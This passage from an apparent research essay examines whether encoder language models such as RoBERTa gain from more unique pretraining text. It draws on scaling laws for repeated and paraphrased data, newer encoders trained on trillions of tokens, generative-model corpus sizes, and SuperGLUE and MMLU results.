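The masked model's advantage disappeared once both models were trained with strong weight decay. The remaining difference does not show that the next-token model was better, because scoring diffusion models gives only an upper limit on their loss. Results were similar for models with 140 million and 664 million parameters.

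Masking still had some value on its own. When Xu and colleagues added a second task to next-token training, predicting the next token with some of the earlier ones masked, the loss fell at every model size. They estimate that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. At 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on BoolQ rose by 10.2 points, but BoolQ scores are noisy and the loss fell by only 0.03 nats.

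Diffusion models mask anywhere from almost none to all of a passage, while RoBERTa masks 15%. The diffusion results still make it plausible that RoBERTa could train on its corpus 50 times without overfitting, but they give no reason to expect an encoder to learn much more from scarce text than a well-tuned generative model.

### How much fifty passes were worth

Two studies from 2026 question whether one constant can describe repetition for every model. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained generative models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens. They kept the form of Muennighoff's formula but let the limit vary:

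R* = K · (U / N)^(−0.42) · N^(−0.41)

K is a constant whose natural logarithm is 10.93. Repeated text is therefore worth less for a larger model and for a model that already has a lot of unique text per parameter. Formulas of this kind had about 40% lower prediction error than those with a constant R*.

For RoBERTa-base, R* comes to about 2.4 instead of 15.4. With that value, repeating its 40 billion tokens could never make them worth more than 135 billion fresh ones. Fresh text at the same training length would be worth more than 15 times as much as the repeated text, rather than 3.3 times.

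Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found instead that repeated text loses its value more slowly when a model has more training tokens per parameter. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on text from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, for 1 to 16 passes. For each model size, they also measured how the loss fell with fresh text, and read the value of repeated tokens directly from that curve. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones, and tokens in further passes were worth less. After eight passes, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average at 5 training tokens per parameter, and about 0.65 of a fresh token at 300.

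Chai and Xiong suggest that the disagreement comes from the method. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeated token from a fitted loss formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss greatly changes the inferred amount of text. When Chai and Xiong applied this method to their own runs, the trend with tokens per parameter disappeared.

They also measured the cost of repetition, meaning how much higher the loss is than after the same amount of training on fresh text:

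extra loss = 0.0203 · (R · N / U)^1.07

The loss is in bits per byte, which does not depend on how the software splits text into tokens. The quantity in brackets is the same as in Lovelace's penalty. For RoBERTa-base it gives 0.003 bits per byte, or about 0.01 nats per token at four bytes per token.

The three formulas therefore give very different answers for the benefit of replacing RoBERTa-base's 50 passes with fresh text at the same training length:

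| Formula | Value of 50 passes over 40 billion tokens | Fall in loss with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 630 billion fresh tokens | 0.035 nats |
| Qin and colleagues | 135 billion fresh tokens | 0.17 nats |
| Chai and Xiong | not calculated | 0.01 nats |

All three figures are extrapolated from generative models. RoBERTa-base saw about 17,000 training tokens per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's runs stopped at 300. On repeated text, Qin's formula was typically off by 3.5% of the loss. At a loss of 3, that is about 0.1 nats, more than half the benefit the formula predicts here. RoBERTa's experiments fit the two smaller figures better than the largest.

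The model may learn little from the last passes even when repetition raises the loss only a little. In Chai and Xiong's results, repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after roughly 2.7 · (D / N)^0.24 passes, where D is the number of tokens seen. That is about 30 passes for RoBERTa-base. By then a model of this size has little left to gain even from fresh text, so replacing the repeated text with new text changes the loss only slightly.

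The effect of model size on the best number of passes over a corpus depends on whether the corpus grows too. With the corpus fixed, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Chai and Xiong argue that several earlier results appear to conflict because researchers held different quantities fixed.

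Training on each part of the corpus several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the whole run, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the models saw the same text the same number of times. An increase of that size is far larger than most of the differences between formulas.

#### Repeating only part of a corpus

Developers often repeat only their scarcest or best text and mix it with plenty of other material. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs on such mixtures at Apple, including some that combined 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English. In these mixtures, developers could repeat the scarce text 15 to 20 times before the model's loss on that kind of text stopped improving. The fresh text seems to keep the model from memorising the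 repeated text.

They also compared a model trained repeatedly on the top 1% of a web collection, ranked by quality, with one trained on the larger set of documents in the rest of the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the first model's loss on high-quality text was 2.80 nats and the second's was 2.33, so repeating the best pages too often was worse than training on slightly poorer ones.

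Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code and found no drop in its average score on 19 natural-language tasks. They suggest that doubling a corpus with code and then training on it four times should be about as good as having eight times as much unique text. That would provide most of the forecast's first tenfold increase without any new English text.

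### Documents with the same meaning

Developers usually remove exact and near-exact copies before training, but their software misses pages that give the same information in different words or languages. Kazdan and colleagues examined whether such pages still count as new text.

During training, each document pushes a model's parameters in a particular direction. The researchers first took 1,000 web documents and compared the push from each with the push from an altered version, such as a German translation. In small models, the two pushes were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English documents. They were more alike in larger and better-trained models, so a translation that starts out as nearly new text becomes partly a repeat as models improve.

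Next they measured how common such documents are. They took 192 million web pages from a deduplicated collection, converted each page into a vector representing its meaning, and calculated its similarity to its nearest neighbour. Nearest neighbours always become more similar as a collection grows, because there are more pages to choose from. Up to about 1 million pages, the similarity followed a power law. Above 10 million, it rose much faster than the power law predicted. The departure was clear at hundreds of billions of tokens, where the forecast's range begins.

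The last experiment tested the effect on training. The models Kazdan and colleagues could train, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, were too small to recognise documents with the same meaning. They therefore used exact repeats as a worst case, drawing training documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so the same document could come up many times. The smaller models did about as well as models trained on almost unrepeated text, but the larger ones fell increasingly far behind. A scaling law fitted to the small models would therefore have predicted too low a loss for the large ones.

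Part of this pattern arises simply because the larger models also trained on more tokens, and so drew each document from the pool more often. But Kazdan and colleagues found that a formula based only on the amount of reuse underestimated the damage in the worst case, and that the loss also depended separately on computation. They take this as a sign that stronger models are more sensitive to repeats. When the formula included computation, its average error was 0.8%. No one has yet shown the same damage from documents that are similar only in meaning.

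These results imply that a model of RoBERTa-base's size would lose little from near-duplicates, because it would still process most rewordings as new text. The large generative models trained since are at greater risk, because they are trained on the largest corpora, which contain the most near-duplicates, and are the best at detecting them.

Redundant text may still help models learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more documents mentioned the relevant fact, and those documents necessarily overlap in meaning. A tenth page about an obscure poet may barely reduce the average loss but still make the model more likely to give the poet's birthplace correctly. Kazdan and colleagues measured only loss, so their results do not show how near-duplicates affect tasks that rely on background knowledge, such as COPA.

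### Paraphrased and synthetic text

Developers can also use one model to write training text for another. The best-studied method is paraphrasing, in which a model rewrites existing pages, for instance as questions and answers. According to Qin and colleagues, Pratyush Maini's team found that rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times faster, and Feiyang Kang's team measured speed-ups of 5 to 10 times when about 30% of the text was rephrased.

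A speed-up means that a model reaches a given level with less training, but it does not show how much better the model can eventually become from the same source text. To measure that limit, Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write up to 16 paraphrases of each document, in styles such as tables and FAQs. They then fitted the same formula as for repetition. The table shows the most each method could add, according to their fitted constants, as a multiple of the original corpus.

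| Model and corpus | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters, 0.6 billion tokens | 14 times | 35 times |
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 125 million parameters, 40 billion tokens (RoBERTa-base) | 2.4 times | 0.08 times |

Paraphrasing works better than repetition for very small models with little text, but its benefit falls quickly as models and corpora grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, it was clearly better than repetition below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse above about 190 million. Extrapolating further, Qin and colleagues expect it to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Paraphrases of RoBERTa's whole corpus would help only as much as about 3 billion fresh tokens. This figure is also an extrapolation, because RoBERTa had a larger corpus and more tokens per parameter than most of their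 runs.

These limits apply to one fairly weak paraphrasing model and four styles of rewriting. A stronger model could add facts and explanations that the original pages lack. The larger speed-ups also come from mixtures that were still mostly original text.

Synthetic text is also limited by its variety. Kazdan and colleagues repeated their count of similar documents on a fully synthetic collection of 44 million documents. Similar documents began to crowd together at about a tenth of the collection size at which they did so among ordinary web pages. A developer who generates ten times more text may therefore get much less than ten times as much variety.

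Qin and colleagues compared loss with average accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and SQuAD, for models trained on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. All the models lay on about the same curve, so paraphrases raised accuracy only to the extent that they lowered the loss.

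## Encoder models retrained on trillions of tokens

The closest test of the forecast comes from newer encoders of about RoBERTa-base's size, trained on up to 30 times as much unique text and fine-tuned on similar tasks. The best of them scores about 3 points higher than RoBERTa-base on GLUE. Better training methods account for part of that gain, and scores flatten after 1 to 3 trillion training tokens, depending on the method.

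### Learning curves up to 8.8 trillion tokens

In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens each. Like RoBERTa, these models learned by filling in masked tokens, but with 30% of each passage masked instead of 15%. The researchers fine-tuned copies saved during training and tested them on GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and BEIR. In SQuAD 2.0, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage or recognise that the passage doesn't contain one. In BEIR, it ranks documents by their relevance to a query. Before testing each copy, they trained it a little further while lowering the learning rate to zero, so that copies from the middle of a run would not look worse than finished models.

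GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 scores flattened at around 1 to 2 trillion tokens for both models. BEIR scores showed no significant improvement after the first test, at 275 billion tokens. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling on both the training text and separate validation text. Park and colleagues conclude that encoders have an upper limit on fine-tuned performance that additional pretraining tokens cannot raise.

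One trillion to 2 trillion tokens is 25 to 50 times RoBERTa's 40 billion, well inside the forecast's range, but the 40 billion counts only unique text, while the new models' figures count all tokens processed in training. Counted that way, RoBERTa-base was trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens, so it had already reached the training length at which the new curves flatten.

The new encoders differ from RoBERTa mainly in how much of that text was unique. Park and colleagues used the same mixture of sources in all their experiments and list its contents in an appendix. The mixture has 1.23 trillion unique tokens, mostly from web pages, with some code, academic papers and mathematics. The table gives estimates of how much of the mixture a model had seen at each stage, assuming the model went through each source once before repeating any of it.

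| Tokens seen | Unique tokens seen | Compared with RoBERTa's 40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 275 billion | 0.28 trillion | 7 times |
| 1 trillion | 0.91 trillion | 23 times |
| 2 trillion | 1.23 trillion | 31 times |
| 8.8 trillion | 1.23 trillion | 31 times |

By 2 trillion tokens the models had used up all the new text, and by the end they had gone through the mixture about seven times on average. The flat stretch from 2 trillion to 8.8 trillion tokens therefore shows the effect of longer training on repeated text, and gives no direct evidence about a corpus 100 times the size of RoBERTa's. The curves also start too late to show what models gain from the first sevenfold increase.

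#### Why the scores flattened while the loss fell

The loss law from generative models suggests that little was left to gain. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, increasing the tokens from 40 billion to 8.8 trillion lowers the loss by 0.24 nats, assuming that repeated tokens are as useful as new ones. About 0.14 nats of that comes before the first test at 275 billion tokens, and only 0.03 nats comes after 2 trillion. A fall that small might not have raised scores measurably.

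The falling validation loss may also overstate how much the models were still learning. Park and colleagues measured it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and their training mixture also includes Wikipedia. Given the mixture's proportions, the full run made about 10 passes through the Wikipedia text. Unless the researchers removed the test articles from the training data, some of the fall in loss could come from memorisation, which would not help on GLUE.

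Limited storage capacity is a less convincing explanation. The larger encoder has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, so it should have taken longer to reach its limit, but its scores flattened at around the same point. The larger model did score higher. In separate runs with 15% masking, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 91.8 on GLUE and the 150-million-parameter model scored 88.9.

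In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of size in Ettin, a family of models trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The encoders' GLUE scores rose from 79.2 at 17 million parameters to 87.2 at 68 million and 91.6 at 1 billion. The gains shrank as the scores approached 100, but the total gain of 12.4 points is much larger than the 3 points separating RoBERTa-base from the best new encoder of similar size.

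### A generative model kept improving

Park and colleagues also compared their larger encoder with SmolLM2, an open generative model with 1.7 billion parameters. They tested saved copies of both on six sets of multiple-choice questions, including BoolQ, one of the five tasks behind the forecast, and reported the average accuracy.

With five solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, both models improved as pretraining continued. The researchers then fine-tuned the copies to follow written instructions (a form of instruction tuning), using about 480,000 examples from a wide range of tasks, all with answer options and short answers. After this tuning, the encoder's scores flattened with further pretraining, as they had on GLUE, while the generative model's kept rising.

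The encoder's later improvement without tuning may therefore have come mostly from getting better at the question format, which it can learn from tuning anyway. The generative model seems to have gained something from further pretraining that tuning could not replace. However, a different team trained SmolLM2, so the two models differ in more than how they learn to predict text. The average also does not show whether BoolQ followed the same pattern as the other tasks.

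The Ettin models allow a better-controlled comparison, because Weller and colleagues trained an encoder and a generative model of each size on the same text with nearly the same settings. Encoders did better when fine-tuned to classify text. On MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2, while a 400-million-parameter generative model scored 88.2. The generative models did better overall when tested without fine-tuning, with large leads on HellaSwag and on trivia questions. A generative model can therefore keep improving for longer and still score lower than an encoder on the kind of task the New York University group used.

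### The ceiling depends on the training method

The limit Park and colleagues found is not a fixed property of encoders. They trained more models with different shares of the text masked, aiming to train each until its scores stopped rising. The table shows the results for encoders with 150 million parameters. The number of predictions is the number of masked tokens a model had to fill in during training.

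| Text masked | Tokens seen | Predictions | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 trillion | 300 billion | 89.5 | 43.5 |
| 15% | 2 trillion | 300 billion | 88.9 | 43.8 |
| 30% | 1 trillion | 300 billion | 88.3 | 44.2 |
| 50% | 1 trillion | 500 billion | 87.5 | 45.0 |

Lowering the share of masked tokens from 50% to 6% raised the GLUE score by 2 points but lowered the BEIR score by 1.5. Park and colleagues attribute the GLUE result to the damage masking does to a passage. A model trained only on half-masked text gets little training on complete sentences, which most GLUE tasks require it to read.

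Earlier researchers recommended masking more than 15% of tokens, especially for larger models, but they trained on only 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. At that scale, a higher masking rate helps because the model learns faster when it has more blanks to fill in each passage. With trillions of tokens, speed matters less, and the disadvantage of having less context around each blank becomes visible.

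Scores also stopped rising later with less masking, at 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens with 3% or 6% masking, compared with 1 trillion to 2 trillion with 15%. A forecast of where an encoder will saturate therefore needs to specify the masking share, even if the model's size and training text stay the same.

The final UltraBERT models were trained on a mix of passages with 5% and 50% masking, with a separate output layer for each rate. The researchers made the small models by cutting down the 1.3-billion-parameter model and training them to imitate its predictions. In a separate test with 15% masking, this method raised the GLUE score of a 380-million-parameter model from 90.2 to 90.8. The text mixture was the same in both cases, so the gain came from using the larger model.

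### GLUE scores since RoBERTa

Several other teams have trained new encoders since 2021. He, Gao and Chen (2021) at Microsoft trained DeBERTaV3 on the same 160 gigabytes of text as RoBERTa. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* and trained it on 2 trillion tokens from undisclosed sources. Weller and colleagues designed Ettin as an open replication of ModernBERT. The table compares the versions closest to RoBERTa-base in size.

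| Model | Unique tokens | Tokens seen | GLUE | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 40 billion | 2.1 trillion | 86.4 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 40 billion | about 2.1 trillion | 88.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | not disclosed | 2 trillion | 88.4 | 89.1 | 86.7 |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | not stated | about 2 trillion | 88.9 | 89.2 | 87.4 |
| UltraBERT, 150 million parameters | 1.23 trillion | 2 trillion | 89.5 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

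All five models saw about 2 trillion tokens, so differences in training length explain little of the rise. More unique text is a more plausible cause, but many other things also changed. ModernBERT has 22 layers to RoBERTa-base's 12, represents word order differently, uses a new vocabulary, masks twice the share of tokens and trains on a corpus that includes code. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much each change contributed.

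One model from the masking experiment is a closer match to RoBERTa-base. Park and colleagues trained it on 2 trillion tokens with the same 15% masking and for nearly the same length, but with 31 times as much unique text. It scored 88.9, which is 2.5 points higher than RoBERTa-base. It also has twice as many layers, about a fifth more parameters and other newer components, and its text came from different sources. Unless some of these other differences lowered its score, the additional text contributed at most 2.5 points.

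#### What DeBERTaV3 gained without more text

DeBERTaV3-base scored 1.7 points higher than RoBERTa-base on GLUE without training on any additional text. Pengcheng He and colleagues trained it for the same number of steps as RoBERTa, with batches of about the same size. Not counting the embeddings for its larger vocabulary, it has the same number of parameters as RoBERTa-base, 86 million.

DeBERTaV3 differs from RoBERTa mainly in its training task, replaced token detection. A smaller model fills the masked positions with plausible words, and DeBERTaV3 classifies each token in the passage as original or replaced. It therefore learns from every token, whereas RoBERTa learns only from the 15% selected for prediction. DeBERTaV3 also keeps separate vectors for a word's content and its position.

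He and colleagues tested the new training task on a much smaller scale, using only Wikipedia and books. A model with DeBERTa's older design, trained to fill in masked tokens, scored 86.3 on MNLI. Replaced token detection and an improved way of sharing word vectors between the two models raised the score to 89.3. RoBERTa-base scored 87.6 with ten times as much text and sixteen times as many training sequences, and ModernBERT scored 89.1 after 2 trillion tokens. Moving to RoBERTa's full corpus and training length added only another 1.3 points.

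GLUE may exaggerate the advantage of this method, because one of its eight tasks, CoLA, involves judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, which closely resembles spotting replaced words. When Park and colleagues gave an existing encoder 100 billion tokens of replaced-token training, its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other seven tasks increased by only 0.5 points.

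Among larger models, DeBERTaV3-large still leads with 91.4 on GLUE, compared with 91.0 for the 380-million-parameter UltraBERT. Without CoLA, they score 93.7 and 93.8. A model trained on RoBERTa's corpus, as DeBERTaV3-large was, can therefore match one trained on 31 times as much unique text, though the two also differ in design and training.

#### One task accounts for half the gain

RTE, an inference task, is part of GLUE and one of the five SuperGLUE tasks behind the forecast. RoBERTa-base scored 78.7 on it, ModernBERT 87.4 and UltraBERT 91.0. GLUE averages eight tasks, so UltraBERT's 12-point lead over RoBERTa-base on RTE adds 1.5 points to its average, half of its total lead.

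We can't tell from the published scores how much of the RTE gain from RoBERTa-base to UltraBERT came from pretraining, so it supports the forecast of substantial gains less strongly than it first appears to. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and its scores depend heavily on how researchers fine-tune a model. Park and colleagues started from a copy of the model that they had already fine-tuned on MNLI, which teaches nearly the same skill with 393,000 examples. BERT-large, an older encoder, scores 70.4 on RTE in He and colleagues' comparison and 83.8 in Park and colleagues', a difference as large as the gain from RoBERTa-base to UltraBERT.

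#### A gain from changing the corpus

The strongest evidence for the value of text comes from Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *NeoBERT*. They started from a model similar to BERT and made one group of changes at a time, fully training a new model after each. Replacing Wikipedia and books with RefinedWeb, a web collection of 600 billion tokens, raised the GLUE score by 3.6%, the largest gain from any change. Doubling the model's size gave the second-largest gain, 2.9%.

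These models were trained on only about 131 billion tokens each, so the gain did not require trillions. The original corpus was less than a tenth the size of RoBERTa's, so some of the gain probably comes from the part of the learning curve below 30 billion words. As in the RoBERTa experiments, the kind of text changed along with the amount.

The finished NeoBERT has 250 million parameters, was trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens and scored 89.0 on GLUE. Le Breton and colleagues thought that encoders could train on even more tokens without saturating. They pointed out that a generative model with 1 billion parameters had trained on up to 9 trillion tokens with no sign of levelling off, and that encoders learn less from each token because they predict only the masked ones. The UltraBERT curves contradict this expectation for fine-tuned tasks, at least with 30% masking and a corpus of 1.23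 trillion tokens.

### More French text at the same training length

A French comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of more unique text. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) trained two French versions of ModernBERT-base on 1 trillion tokens each. One made more than three passes over a corpus of 275 billion tokens, while the other used a corpus of 1 trillion tokens without repetition. These corpora contain about 7 and 25 times as much unique text as RoBERTa's.

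| Task | 275 billion unique tokens | 1 trillion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 92.03 | 91.80 |
| Question answering (F1) | 81.34 | 81.11 |
| Question answering (exact answers) | 61.47 | 62.07 |
| Classifying reviews | 95.18 | 95.04 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 92.79 | 92.55 |
| Inference | 83.28 | 83.66 |

The model trained on more text scored slightly lower on four of the six measures. After both models were trained further on longer documents, it scored slightly higher on four. No difference was larger than 0.9 points in either comparison, and most were within the variation between fine-tuning runs.

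The larger corpus was also cleaner, because Antoun and colleagues had filtered it for quality. This should have helped the model, so the lack of a clear gain is more surprising, although filtering could also have removed useful variety. The model trained on this corpus did reach its plateau sooner.

Antoun and colleagues suggest that either more data brings diminishing returns or the French tests are too easy to show further progress. Easy tests can't be the full explanation, because scores still rose when the model and its training task were better. They also tested CamemBERTaV2, a French model with DeBERTaV3's design, trained on only one pass through the 275-billion-token corpus. It beat both ModernBERT versions on every measure, including by more than 1 point on inference and by at least 1.7 points on question answering (F1).

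This result also fits the evidence on repetition. A model of this size, trained for fewer than four passes over 275 billion tokens, should gain little from replacing the repeats with new text. Training longer on a larger corpus could still help, but the UltraBERT curves suggest that those gains would be small too.

### The SuperGLUE tasks still need a direct test

GLUE is an imperfect substitute for the tasks in the forecast. It is easier than SuperGLUE, and most of its tasks depend less on pretraining than COPA or CommitmentBank do, because they have far more training examples. SuperGLUE scores could therefore keep rising with more pretraining data even if GLUE scores stay flat.

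The closest SuperGLUE evidence comes from T5's baseline model, which gained 2.5 points when Raffel and colleagues trained it on about 1 trillion tokens instead of 34 billion. The gain is about six times the standard deviation between repeated runs, so it is unlikely to be noise. But the longer run had too little unique text to cover even the first tenfold increase in the forecast, and RoBERTa-base had already trained for twice as long as that run.

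The main results of the newer encoder studies include RTE, but they include BoolQ only as part of an average and omit COPA, CommitmentBank and WiC. They therefore do not provide a learning curve for one family of encoders on the original five tasks across the forecast's range.

Researchers could now produce a learning curve that extends to 2 trillion tokens without any new large-scale pretraining. Weller and colleagues released 236 saved copies of each Ettin model, one for every 8.5 billion tokens, and the training text in the order the model saw it. A researcher could take the copies of the 150-million-parameter encoder saved at around 40 billion, 400 billion and 2 trillion tokens, briefly train each with a falling learning rate, and fine-tune it on the five tasks. Fine-tuning each copy several times would reduce the noise on the smallest tasks. The copies would still differ in training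 length as well as unique text, and the curve would stop at about half of the forecast's upper limit of 4 trillion tokens.

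## Generative models trained on ten to a thousand times more text

Since 2020, developers have trained generative models on about ten to a thousand times as much text as RoBERTa's corpus contained, and these models do far better on tests of language understanding. Developers also enlarged the models and improved their training, so the extra text was only one cause of the improvement. The forecast's benchmark, SuperGLUE, can't show how much the text contributed, because an encoder trained on no more text than RoBERTa passed SuperGLUE's human baseline less than two months after the preprint appeared.

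### Corpus sizes since 2020

The table lists some of the largest models whose developers have published a token count. It compares each count with the 40 billion tokens of unique text in RoBERTa's corpus and with the 2.1 trillion tokens, including repeats, on which RoBERTa-base was trained.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens seen | Compared with 40 billion | Compared with 2.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
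| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 7.5 times | 0.14 times |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 20 times | 0.4 times |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 35 times | 0.7 times |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | up to 405 billion | 15 trillion | 375 times | 7 times |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | up to 235 billion | 36 trillion | 900 times | 17 times |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 390 times | 7 times |
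| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 times | 14 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 825 times | 16 times |

GPT-3 and Chinchilla had much more text than RoBERTa, but RoBERTa-base was trained on more tokens in total than either because training repeated its corpus about 50 times. Of the models in the table, only Llama 3 and the later ones exceed RoBERTa-base in both corpus size and total training tokens. The largest published total is still the 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 from 2025, a thousand times the size of RoBERTa's corpus. The largest total among the 2026 models here is 33 trillion, for *DeepSeek-V4*.

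These multiples overstate the growth in English text. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus that includes Korean, source code, mathematics, and questions and answers written by other models. Token counts also depend on the model's vocabulary. *Motif 3* counts 12.5 trillion tokens, but estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with other models' vocabularies, over a fifth more.

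Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. The published totals in the table grew more slowly, by a factor of about 2.6 a year between GPT-3 and Qwen3, and have not grown since. Developers may be running short of unused text, or the largest corpora may belong to companies that no longer publish figures. Some developers also train a finished model on more data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Moonshot AI had trained the base version of Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, which brings its total to about 30 trillion.

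OpenAI stopped publishing corpus sizes in 2023, starting with GPT-4. Google gave a figure for PaLM and still gives one for Gemma, its family of small open models, but not for its Gemini models. Anthropic has not published token counts for its Claude models. These three companies make the strongest public models, so the best evidence about very large corpora comes from somewhat weaker models.

### SuperGLUE passed its human baseline without more text

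When Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE in 2019, they estimated that people score 89.8 on it. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that its largest encoder reached 89.9 on 29 December 2020. By 6 January 2021, an ensemble of DeBERTa models had scored 90.3, and a Google system based on T5 had scored 90.2. The table shows accuracy on the five tasks behind the forecast, along with the benchmark's overall average.

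| Task | RoBERTa, 355 million parameters | T5, 11 billion | DeBERTa, 1.5 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.1 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| CommitmentBank | 95.2 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| COPA | 90.6 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| RTE | 88.2 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | 69.9 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| SuperGLUE average | 84.6 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.8 |

DeBERTa scored 5.3 points higher than RoBERTa with a corpus of the same size, 160 gigabytes. It had four times as many parameters, a larger vocabulary and a new way of representing word order. Its fine-tuning method also changed the input slightly so that the model learned to give stable answers. T5 was trained on about five times as much unique text as DeBERTa and had seven times as many parameters, but scored 0.6 points lower.

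He et al. trained the smaller DeBERTa models on less text than RoBERTa. They used 78 gigabytes, leaving out RoBERTa's news articles, and about half as many training sequences. The DeBERTa model with as many layers as the larger RoBERTa still scored higher on GLUE, 90.0 to 88.8.

Scores therefore rose substantially soon after the forecast, but without the additional text that it predicted would raise them. This gain neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, but it shows that a higher SuperGLUE score alone isn't evidence for it.

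DeBERTa passed the human baseline overall, but on the five tasks behind the forecast it averaged 90.8 and people averaged 92.3. BoolQ was the only one of the five on which it scored higher than people. Most of its overall lead came from two reading tasks outside the forecast, ReCoRD and especially MultiRC. On MultiRC, it answered 63.7% of questions completely correctly, compared with 51.9% for people.

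Generative models are hard to place on this scale because researchers usually test them without fine-tuning. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) compares DeBERTa with GPT-3 using one solved example in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 68.9 and DeBERTa 68.4, although GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters and was trained on 7.5 times as much text. Fine-tuning raises DeBERTa's score by more than 20 points, so the test method can change a score more than the extra text is likely to.

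Google fine-tuned PaLM, and it scored 90.4. PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the largest DeBERTa and was trained on about 20 times as much text, but it scored only half a point higher.

### What later scores can still show

PaLM's small gain may reflect SuperGLUE's limited room for improvement more than the value of additional text. DeBERTa scored 96.8% on COPA, missing only 16 of the 500 test questions. The standard error at that score is about 0.8 points, so even a model that corrected half of the remaining mistakes would lead by only about two standard errors.

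Wrong labels lower the ceiling further. Suppose a fraction e of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong. A model that is truly right with probability a, and is no more likely to err on mislabelled questions, gets a measured accuracy of

a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · e

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a rise in true accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the score from 86.0% to 94.1%. A model can score above 95% only by agreeing with some of the mistakes, for instance because it learned the annotators' habits during fine-tuning. SuperGLUE's true error rate is uncertain, but people score only 80% on WiC, so many of its labels are at least debatable. Newer tests also contain mistakes. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the MMLU exam questions and estimated that 6.5% of them contain errors.

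Leakage, by contrast, inflates scores. A larger web corpus is more likely to include test questions, and a model that has memorised the answers can score well without understanding the text. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for passages that also appear in benchmarks, and found overlaps in more than 90% of the examples in three reading tests. In every case its researchers inspected, the corpus contained the passage but not the question and answer. They had meant to remove such overlaps before training, but a software error left some in, and retraining would have cost too much.

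SuperGLUE's organisers score the test set on their own server and keep the labels private. But the training and development examples are public, so any web crawl since 2019 may include them, and researchers often report scores on the development set. A model's score can therefore rise partly because its pretraining text contained the examples it is scored on. Scores on an old benchmark can also stay flat while models improve.

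### Separating text from size

Meta's Llama models allow a rough separation of text from model size, because the company trained two generations at similar sizes. It published the following MMLU scores for the base models, before any fine-tuning:

| | 2 trillion tokens (Llama 2) | 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 billion parameters | 45.7 | 66.6 |
| 70 billion parameters | 69.7 | 79.5 |

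With 7.5 times more text, the small model gained 21 points and the large one 10. Making the model about nine or ten times larger added 24 points with the smaller corpus and 13 with the larger. More text and a larger model therefore raised scores by similar amounts over this range. But for Llama 3, Meta also filtered the text more carefully, added a larger share of code and enlarged the vocabulary, so the gains of 21 and 10 points include the effects of those changes.

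DeepSeek's results show that more text and better methods can make up for a smaller model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Its predecessor, V3.2, has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the base version of Flash does better than V3.2 on most of the company's benchmarks. Flash was trained on 32 trillion tokens, about twice as many as V3.2, but its design and training algorithm are also new.

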